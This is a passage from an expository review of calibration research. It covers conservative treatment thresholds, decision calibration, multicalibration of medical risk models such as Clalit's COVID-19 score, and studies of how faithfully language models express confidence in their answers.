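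With α = 0.1, the true risk at a prediction of 0.5 can be 0.1 higher or lower, so moving a threshold of 0.5 would only make one of the two mistakes worse. The fact that one mistake is more harmful than the other isn't enough to justify moving the threshold either. At a threshold of 0.2, the benefit of a correct treatment is four times the harm of a needless one, but the threshold still stays at 0.2.

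Expected error moves the threshold further because the errors can be concentrated in a few patients. At a cut-off of 0.09, 11% of patients could have a prediction of 0.09 and all have the disease, while everyone else's prediction is exactly right. The average error is still 0.1. The cut-off has to fall to 0.047 to bring the regret from such cases down to the regret from needless treatment.

The improvement in the worst case is sometimes slight. For a threshold of 0.095, the largest possible regret, measured in needless treatments per patient, falls only from 1.05 to 1. But for a threshold of 0.05, it falls from 2 to 1, and the rule is to treat everyone. When t is below α, any lower cut-off, down to 0, has the same worst-case regret as the one in the table. Of these, the formulas give the cut-off closest to t, a sensible choice because it changes the fewest decisions if the predictor is better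 than the doctor feared.

### A test on brain-injury patients

Rothblum and Yona tested the rule on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries in two trials of the drug Tirilazad. Within six months, 23% of them had died. A logistic regression trained on 80% of the patients predicted these deaths with good overall calibration, and it was clinically useful at thresholds between about 0.1 and 0.4.

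They first gave the rule the model's actual error on the test patients, over 100 random splits of the data. Net benefit rose slightly when the rule used expected error, but often fell when it used maximum error. Few patients have a high predicted risk, so the observed frequencies at high risks are unreliable and the maximum error is large. The rule then applies this large α at low risks too, where the model was working well. Even the small gain with expected error required knowing the error on the test patients, which a hospital would not know in advance.

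They then trained models on 20% to 80% of the data and tried α = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. With little training data, the therapeutic threshold led to harm and the conservative threshold reduced it. With more training data, a large α greatly reduced net benefit. These results average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which gives a lot of weight to thresholds at which even the baseline model is not useful.

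In another test, Rothblum and Yona trained a model on all patients but left out whether they had hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, before or at admission. The model was much less well calibrated for patients with hypoxia, and at some thresholds using it was worse than having no model. The conservative threshold for expected error, with α = 0.2, removed nearly all of this harm.

The rule removed harm mostly by making the same decision for every patient, whatever the model predicted. With α = 0.2, it leaves thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 unchanged, so it can only have removed harm outside that range. It treats everyone when the threshold is below 0.167 and no one when it is above 0.833. This is sensible when a model is harmful, but recalibrating for patients with hypoxia could have made the predictions useful for them.

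### How realistic the assumptions are

The rule needs a value for α that holds for the patients a hospital will treat, and the experiments show that a wrong guess leads to worse decisions. A hospital that has outcomes for enough similar patients can estimate α, but it can also use those outcomes to recalibrate the model. The rule is therefore most useful before outcomes are available, when α is hardest to estimate.

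Kurtz and van Parys (2026) avoid this problem in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* with a method that does not need a limit on the prediction error. They compare a decision's worst-case loss with the lowest worst-case loss that someone who knew the size of the error could achieve. Their method controls this gap for all possible error sizes at once, and it applies to optimisation problems in general.

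The worst case may also be too pessimistic. For expected error, it involves a model that predicts a risk of under 5% for a tenth of all patients when everyone in that tenth has the disease, which a hospital would probably notice. Rothblum and Yona suggest using patient records without outcomes to find out how many people receive each prediction. If only 2% of patients have predictions near the threshold, moving it slightly affects at most those 2%, but the current rule has to allow for a population in which everyone is near the threshold.

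The formulas also cover only yes/no outcomes and a choice between two actions. With more outcomes, even approximate calibration becomes hard to achieve. A forecast for ten possible diagnoses, with each probability rounded to the nearest tenth, can take 92,378 values, and full calibration requires the observed frequencies of the diagnoses to match the forecast for each one.

### Decision calibration

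Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, show that decision calibration, a much weaker property, can be enough. A forecast is decision calibrated if, for each available action, the average forecast equals the average outcome among the cases where the forecast makes that action look best. For a choice between treating and not treating, this requires only two checks, one for patients predicted above the threshold and one for those below.

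Kiyani and colleagues prove that if a decision-maker knows only that a forecast is decision calibrated, acting as if the forecast were correct maximizes worst-case expected utility. Because expected utility depends only on averages, this rule gives the same expected utility in every world where the forecast is decision calibrated. In one of these worlds the forecast is exactly right, and no other rule can do better there, so no other rule can guarantee a higher expected utility.

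Another rule can still do better in the real world. Suppose the treatment threshold is 0.05. Of the patients with predictions below it, half have a predicted risk of 0.02 and a true risk of 0.06, and the other half have a predicted risk of 0.04 and a true risk of 0. The average prediction and the average true risk are both 0.03, so the forecast passes, and the doctor treats none of these patients. Treating the first half would be better, but someone who knows only that the averages match has no reason to pick that half, and treating them would do harm if the forecasts were correct.

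The theorem doesn't conflict with Rothblum and Yona's advice to move the threshold, because the two results make different assumptions. Rothblum and Yona allow every prediction to be off in the same direction, which decision calibration rules out. The program that predicted 1 for everyone fails the check, since its average prediction is 1 and the average outcome is 0.95. The theorem needs the checks to hold exactly, though Kiyani and colleagues also discuss approximate versions in the paper as published in 2026. It also assumes that the decision-maker cares only about averages and would not accept a worse average to avoid a disaster.

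One forecast can serve many decision-makers. For five hospitals with different thresholds, the forecast needs to pass ten checks in total, and each hospital can then act on it directly.

If a forecast is not decision calibrated, the rule with the best worst-case utility can differ from acting on the forecast. Kiyani and colleagues tested this cautious rule on models, assuming only that the errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts, a property that ordinary training for squared error tends to produce. In one test, a bike-rental company chooses its staffing from predicted demand. On ordinary data, the cautious rule had an average utility of 0.463, about 2% below the 0.474 from acting on the forecast. On data constructed to hurt whoever acts on the forecast, it averaged 0.412, about 5% above the other rule's 0.393.

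### Multicalibration in medicine

In the conference version of their paper, Rothblum and Yona (2023) apply the conservative threshold to demographic groups, assuming a limit on the calibration error within each group. Multicalibration, which is calibration within every group in a chosen collection, provides such a limit. Yona co-authored two studies that used multicalibration on patients of Clalit Health Services, a large healthcare organisation in Israel.

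Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, looked at two widely used risk scores, the Pooled Cohort Equations for cardiovascular disease (1,021,041 patients) and FRAX for bone fractures (1,116,324 patients). Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many groups defined by combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. They corrected the scores with an adapted version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm. The variance across groups in how average predicted risk compared with observed risk then fell by 98.8% for the heart score and 94.3% for the fracture score.

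These figures concern averages within groups, which is closer to multiaccuracy than to multicalibration, so they do not show whether predictions near a treatment threshold are right. Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*, note that the study tested the corrected scores on patients whose data the algorithm had not used, but that all these patients came from Clalit. The smallest groups had 5,000 members, so the results provide little evidence about smaller minorities.

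The other study used multicalibration when there were no individual outcomes. In early 2020, before anyone in Israel had died of COVID-19, Clalit needed to know which of its members were most at risk from it. In *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model*, Barda, Riesel and colleagues (2020) built a model of severe respiratory infection and sepsis from the records of about a million members. They then used multicalibration to adjust its predictions to the COVID-19 death rates that other countries had reported by age and sex. The largest corrections raised the predicted risks for older people.

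Clalit began using the model in mid-March. Doctors phoned members with a predicted risk of at least 10% to explain the danger, and reconsidered them for hospital admission if they became infected. Barda and colleagues later checked the model on 4,179 patients, of whom 143 died. A 5% cut-off marked 15% of the patients as high-risk, including 88% of those who died. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) criteria marked 40% of the patients, including 98% of those who died.

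If the therapeutic threshold is 5%, the benefit of one correct warning equals the harm of 19 needless ones. The model's net benefit is then about 0.45 per patient, compared with about 0.27 for the CDC criteria. The CDC criteria do better than the model at this cut-off only if the benefit of one correct warning exceeds the harm of about 70 needless ones.

The recalibrated model also had a higher net benefit than the original at the thresholds Clalit used. But the original predicted a different outcome, and its risk estimates were too low for COVID-19. Multiplying them all by the same factor might have achieved much of the gain, so the comparison does not show how much the corrections for each group added.

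In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of choosing the groups for multicalibration. Their models predicted which emergency patients two Boston hospitals would admit. One version used groups based on race, ethnicity and gender separately, and the other used their combinations, such as Asian women. The table shows the average expected calibration error (ECE) across the combined groups.

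| Hospital | Visits | No correction | Separate groups | Combined groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel Deaconess | 160,016 | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Boston Children's | 22,222 | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |

The models separated patients who were later admitted from the others about as well as before. But most of the calibration error remained, even though the algorithm's target was an error of at most 0.01. One likely reason is a lack of data. The algorithm skipped any combination of group and prediction range with less than 0.1% of the training data. At the children's hospital that is about 11 visits, so some corrections were based on very few patients.

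### Recalibrating without asking why

*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) argues against correcting a model before finding out why it is wrong. Co-author Andrew Vickers helped develop the net benefit analysis that Rothblum and Yona build on.

Their main example is a model that predicts whether cancer will return after surgery. Hospital A developed the model, and hospital B finds it miscalibrated because pathologists there grade tumours differently. If hospital B recalibrates the model and other hospitals adopt the new version, their predictions may get worse, since most of them may grade tumours as hospital A does. And if hospital B is about to switch to hospital A's grading method, the original model will soon be better there too.

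Swaminathan and colleagues also give real cases, including a model that underestimated the risk of prostate cancer, perhaps because doctors had begun to take twelve tissue samples per biopsy instead of six. Another possible cause was that the study behind the model recorded family history for every participant, while ordinary medical records may mention it only when a relative's cancer was serious. Such explanations help every hospital that uses the model, unlike a numerical correction, which helps only where the same conditions hold.

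The objection applies to multicalibration, which corrects any calibration gap it finds in a group, whatever its cause. Swaminathan and colleagues also note that adjusting a model's baseline risk for an ethnic group amounts to adding race as a factor, which many researchers reject unless there is a strong causal reason. Conservative thresholds leave the model unchanged, but they don't address the cause of the error either.

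Some evidence suggests that corrections can last when conditions change. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, corrected models on one population and tested them on others that differed by place and time or through migration. The average error across groups was still 71.8% lower than without the correction. This makes the objection less pressing for such shifts, but a sudden change in how pathologists grade tumours could still undo a correction.

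Swaminathan and colleagues accept recalibration once someone has looked into the causes, but they admit that hospitals may lack the expertise and data to do this. With hundreds of overlapping groups, nobody can investigate every gap, but the size of the algorithm's correction for each group can show where to look first. In the COVID-19 model, the largest corrections were for older people, clearly because the original model predicted other illnesses and COVID-19 was especially deadly for the old.

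## Language model confidence and what carries over from the theory

Large language models often give wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones. A score for how likely an answer is to be right is a predicted probability, so researchers can correct it with multicalibration, and several teams have done so. In her work on language models, Yona instead studies whether the confidence expressed in an answer's wording matches how consistently the model gives that answer.

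### Multicalibrating confidence scores

Medical records list traits such as age and sex that define groups, but a question typed into a chatbot has no such list. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) created groups by clustering questions with similar meanings, and also by having a language model answer yes-or-no queries about each question, such as whether it concerned mathematics or needed at least high-school knowledge. Without such groups, a confidence score could stay too low for questions about US state capitals and too high for requests for academic citations.

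They started with a score obtained by asking the model whether its answer was true and comparing the probabilities of the replies "True" and "False". They then corrected this score using labelled answers from four models on six sets of questions. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, multicalibration reduced the mean squared error from 0.305 to 0.225. A simple rescaling of all scores, which ignores groups, reduced it to 0.228, so most of the gain did not depend on groups. Results within subjects were similar. In law, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.126 to 0.0085 with multicalibration and to 0.0096 with rescaling.

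The basic multicalibration algorithm did worse than rescaling, with an error of 0.252 on MMLU. It corrects one combination of group and confidence level at a time, and some combinations contain so few answers that it fits noise. The better figures come from a version that pools neighbouring confidence levels and stops once the error on validation data no longer falls.

Groups helped more with computer code. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, collected 171,420 attempts at programming problems from three models and tested which programs worked. They grouped the attempts by complexity, length and programming language. The table gives some of their Brier skill scores, where 1 means perfect predictions, 0 is the score for always predicting the average success rate, and negative scores are worse than that.

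| Model and benchmark | No correction | Ordinary calibration | Basic multicalibration | Improved multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | −0.543 | 0.383 | 0.232 | 0.480 |
| GPT-OSS, LiveCodeBench | −0.075 | 0.237 | 0.412 | 0.764 |
| GPT-OSS, MultiPL-E | −2.073 | 0.069 | −1.856 | 0.103 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, McEval | −0.670 | 0.112 | −0.039 | 0.479 |

The improved algorithm beat ordinary calibration in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, while the basic one did worse than ordinary calibration in seven. The large gain for GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench probably came from groups based on code length, which can identify answers without any runnable code. Most of this model's failures were of that kind. Groups also helped with Qwen3-Coder's Rust programs, where the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.25 after a standard rescaling, which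 corresponds to a typical gap of 50 percentage points. Improved multicalibration reduced it to 0.036, or about 19 points.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) added groups based on how a model reasoned. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a language model can check these steps for signs such as expressed doubt. In a test with Qwen3-8B, a score already multicalibrated by topic gave one set of answers about computer security an average confidence of 76.1%, and 74.7% of them were right. But only 50.0% were right when the reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

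Adding groups of this kind lowered the mean squared error by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions. The written reasoning does not have to accurately reflect how the model reached its answer, as long as the signs in it correlate with errors. Like the other methods, this one needs labelled answers to questions similar to the ones people will ask later.

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to language models that compare two answers in place of a human rater. Such judges may favour the answer shown first, the longer answer or an answer from their own model family. The method reduced calibration errors on five datasets, even in groups that were not specified to the algorithm. But the algorithm uses a numerical representation of the answers, which may not capture a bias. A judge with a confidence of 1/2 in every comparison can then appear perfectly calibrated,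 even if people always prefer the first answer in half of the comparisons and the second in the other half. Specifying which comparisons belong to the affected group solves this problem.

### Confidence, decisiveness and faithfulness

All these methods attach a number to an answer and leave its wording alone. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, study the wording. They define three quantities:

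- The intrinsic confidence of a claim is the share of repeated answers to the same question that do not contradict it.
- The decisiveness of a claim is the probability that a reader would give it, judging only by how the answer is worded.
- The faithfulness of an answer is 1 minus the gap between decisiveness and confidence, averaged over its claims.

Suppose a model names the director of a film, and 4 of 10 repeated answers contradict it. The model's confidence is then 0.6. A flat assertion has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness is 0.6. If the model instead adds a hedge that readers take to mean 60%, faithfulness is 1. The same hedge on a claim that no repeated answer contradicts would score only 0.6, because the measure penalizes unnecessary hedging as much as missing hedging. Answers that differ only in how specific they are do not lower confidence. For example, "Honolulu" and "Hawaii"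 do not contradict each other as answers to where Barack Obama was born.

Yona and colleagues sampled 20 extra answers per question and used a language model to rate decisiveness and find contradictions. On 100 examples, the resulting confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

Average faithfulness is a poor way to compare models. If a model's answers never include hedges, its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, so it scores 0.9 on easy questions where its average confidence is 0.9. Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), which sorts answers into ten bands by confidence, averages faithfulness within each band and gives every band equal weight. Under cMFG, a model whose answers never include hedges scores about 0.5, the average of confidence levels spread evenly from 0 to 1.

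Without special instructions, five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions, because they did not hedge. When the researchers asked the models to express uncertainty, the best score rose to 0.70, but their hedges were only weakly related to their confidence. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that leading models still typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

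They describe 0.5 as the score of wording that is independent of confidence. That is true if a model states every answer flatly or chooses at random between full certainty and none, but a model that hedged every answer at 50% would score higher. It would be off by 0.25 on average across the ten confidence bands and score 0.75, although its wording would be the same for firm and shaky answers. A score of 0.5 from a model that never hedges does mean that its wording gives no information about its confidence, but a higher score does not prove that a model's wording is informative. To establish that, researchers also have to check whether decisiveness rises with confidence.

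### MetaFaith

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on 10 datasets, from trivia to mathematics. When the prompt did not mention uncertainty, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best simple prompt for each dataset, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.62.

Their own method changes only the instructions. A language model writes one instruction, used for every question, that describes the target model as good at judging its own uncertainty and gives examples of hedging phrases. Average cMFG rose by up to 0.30 compared with no request for uncertainty and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request, while accuracy stayed about the same. Twenty differently worded versions of the instruction gave similar results. Human raters preferred the new answers to those from the simple request in 83% of comparisons.

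Liu and colleagues also tested how much the description of self-knowledge contributed. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, GPT-4o mini had a cMFG score of 0.57 with the simple request and 0.75 with the full instruction. With the hedging examples but not the description, it scored 0.68 to 0.69, so more than half of the gain came from the examples. Hedging every answer at 50% would also score 0.75, so the cMFG scores alone are not enough to conclude that the model got better at matching its hedges to its confidence.

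Methods that make confidence match accuracy can reduce faithfulness. Two such methods cut GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score (cMFG) on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because cMFG cannot fall below about 0.2 if the answers cover all ten confidence bands. A third method, which only rescales the confidence scores, raised faithfulness in some cases and lowered it in others. Liu and colleagues conclude that matching accuracy and matching the model's own confidence are separate tasks.

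### The case for answering and hedging

The 2026 paper argues that models should hedge uncertain answers instead of withholding them. Its argument runs as follows:

1. On simple factual questions, most progress has come from storing more facts in models, not from making them better at telling what they know from what they don't.
2. Calibration does not imply discrimination, which is how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. A score of 0.6 for every answer is perfectly calibrated if 60% of the answers are right, but it does not help anyone find the wrong ones.
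3. The confidence scores available today discriminate only moderately.
4. A model that withholds uncertain answers to avoid errors therefore has to withhold many right answers too.
5. If "hallucination" means a confident error and not just any error, a model can avoid hallucinating by giving those answers with a hedge.
6. This is feasible because a hedge only has to match the model's own confidence, which is computable from the model itself.

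The evidence on discrimination is a set of published AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On realistic factual questions, most values lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

To estimate how many correct answers a model loses by withholding uncertain ones, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. The confidence scores distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, and the researchers then calibrated them almost perfectly. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. These error rates are shares of all questions, so the model would answer 36% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and about one in eight of the answers it gave would still be wrong. The loss would be about 28% of correct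 answers with an AUROC of 0.85, and would become negligible only at 0.95 or above.

Hedging avoids this loss partly by redefining the problem. A wrong answer is still wrong when it is hedged, and a user who needs the right one still has to decide whether to rely on it. The benefit is that the user makes this decision and may know how serious a mistake would be, like a doctor who chooses a treatment threshold.

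The argument also depends on calibration. If a model faithfully expresses 60% confidence in an answer, about 60% of its repeated answers would agree with that one, but the answer may not have a 60% chance of being right. Yona and colleagues assume in their main example that the two figures are equal. When they differ, a faithful hedge can mislead a user who takes it to show how likely the answer is to be right.

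A faithful model can still be confidently wrong. The 2024 paper gives the example of a model trained on conspiracy forums. If the model repeats the same falsehood every time, its confidence is 1, so stating the falsehood without hedging is perfectly faithful. The 2026 paper calls such cases "honest mistakes" and leaves them to efforts to improve models' knowledge.

Access to a search engine could correct some of these mistakes, but Yona and colleagues argue that it makes awareness of uncertainty more important. A model still has to decide when to search and how much weight to give a source that conflicts with its own answer.

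### Hidden truth signals and user preferences

Some researchers think that models already contain a signal of truth that better methods could extract. Yona and colleagues consider the search worthwhile but doubt that one such signal covers the vast number of obscure facts, since existing methods generalize poorly. They add that a model's confidence is already accessible and that training and prompting can use it now. This is a good reason to work on hedging today, but better methods could eventually make the case for it much weaker. If they raised AUROC to 0.95, models could withhold uncertain answers and lose few correct ones.

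Others object that users prefer decisive answers and may see hedging as a sign of incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that their proposal covers factual questions, not creative writing, and that a hedge can be confined to a single date or line of code. This answers the concern about clutter, but companies that train models on user ratings may still end up rewarding confidence. The 83% preference for MetaFaith's answers does not show whether users prefer hedged answers to decisive ones, because both sets of answers came from models asked to express uncertainty.

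### How the later work relates to the theory

Neither the 2024 paper nor the 2026 paper cites any of Yona's three theory papers, and the text of *MetaFaith* does not draw on them. The connections below are this report's interpretation.

The constant score of 0.6 resembles the prediction of 1/2 for two halves of patients that no efficient algorithm can tell apart. Both are calibrated, and neither distinguishes one case from another. But 1/2 was the best feasible prediction for those patients, while asking a language model the question again can usually give a more accurate score than 0.6. Suppose 100 answers all have a score of 0.6. For 50 of them, repeated answers mostly agree, and 45 of these are right. Of the other 50, 15 are right. The test "repeated answers agree and the answer is right" accepts real outcomes with probability 0.45, but it accepts outcomes drawn from the score with probability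 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The constant score therefore fails outcome indistinguishability (OI) if the class of distinguishers includes this test.

In these terms, the dispute about hidden truth signals is about which tests are possible. The AUROC figures cover only the tests that researchers have tried so far. Those who expect a truth signal think a new test could separate correct answers from incorrect ones, as a new scan could separate the two halves of patients.

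Calibrating within finer groups is one way to correct errors that cancel out in an average. The constant score in the example has no calibration error, but its mean squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Calibrating the two groups of 50 separately gives scores of 0.9 and 0.3, which lowers the squared error to 0.15 and raises AUROC from 0.5 to 0.81. Multicalibration can therefore improve discrimination, but only if the available groups differ in accuracy. The computer-security answers differed in accuracy once Fedorova and colleagues grouped them by reasoning.

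Faithfulness departs further from the theory because its target is the model's own state rather than the world. A patient has only one outcome, but a language model can answer the same question many times, so a claim that it would repeat an answer 60% of the time is easy to check. With 20 repetitions, the estimate is typically off by about 0.1. Repeating the question avoids the problem of individual probabilities, but the probability then describes the model's next answer rather than the facts.

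The two approaches can therefore assign different confidence to the same answer. If the model trained on conspiracy forums is right about only 20% of its claims on some topic, multicalibration would lower their scores to about 0.2, while faithful wording would still state them without hedging. A company could show both, with the wording reflecting the model's consistency and a label beside the answer giving the success rate of similar answers. The success rate matters more to someone deciding whether to believe the answer, but unlike consistency, it can't be estimated without labelled answers to similar questions.
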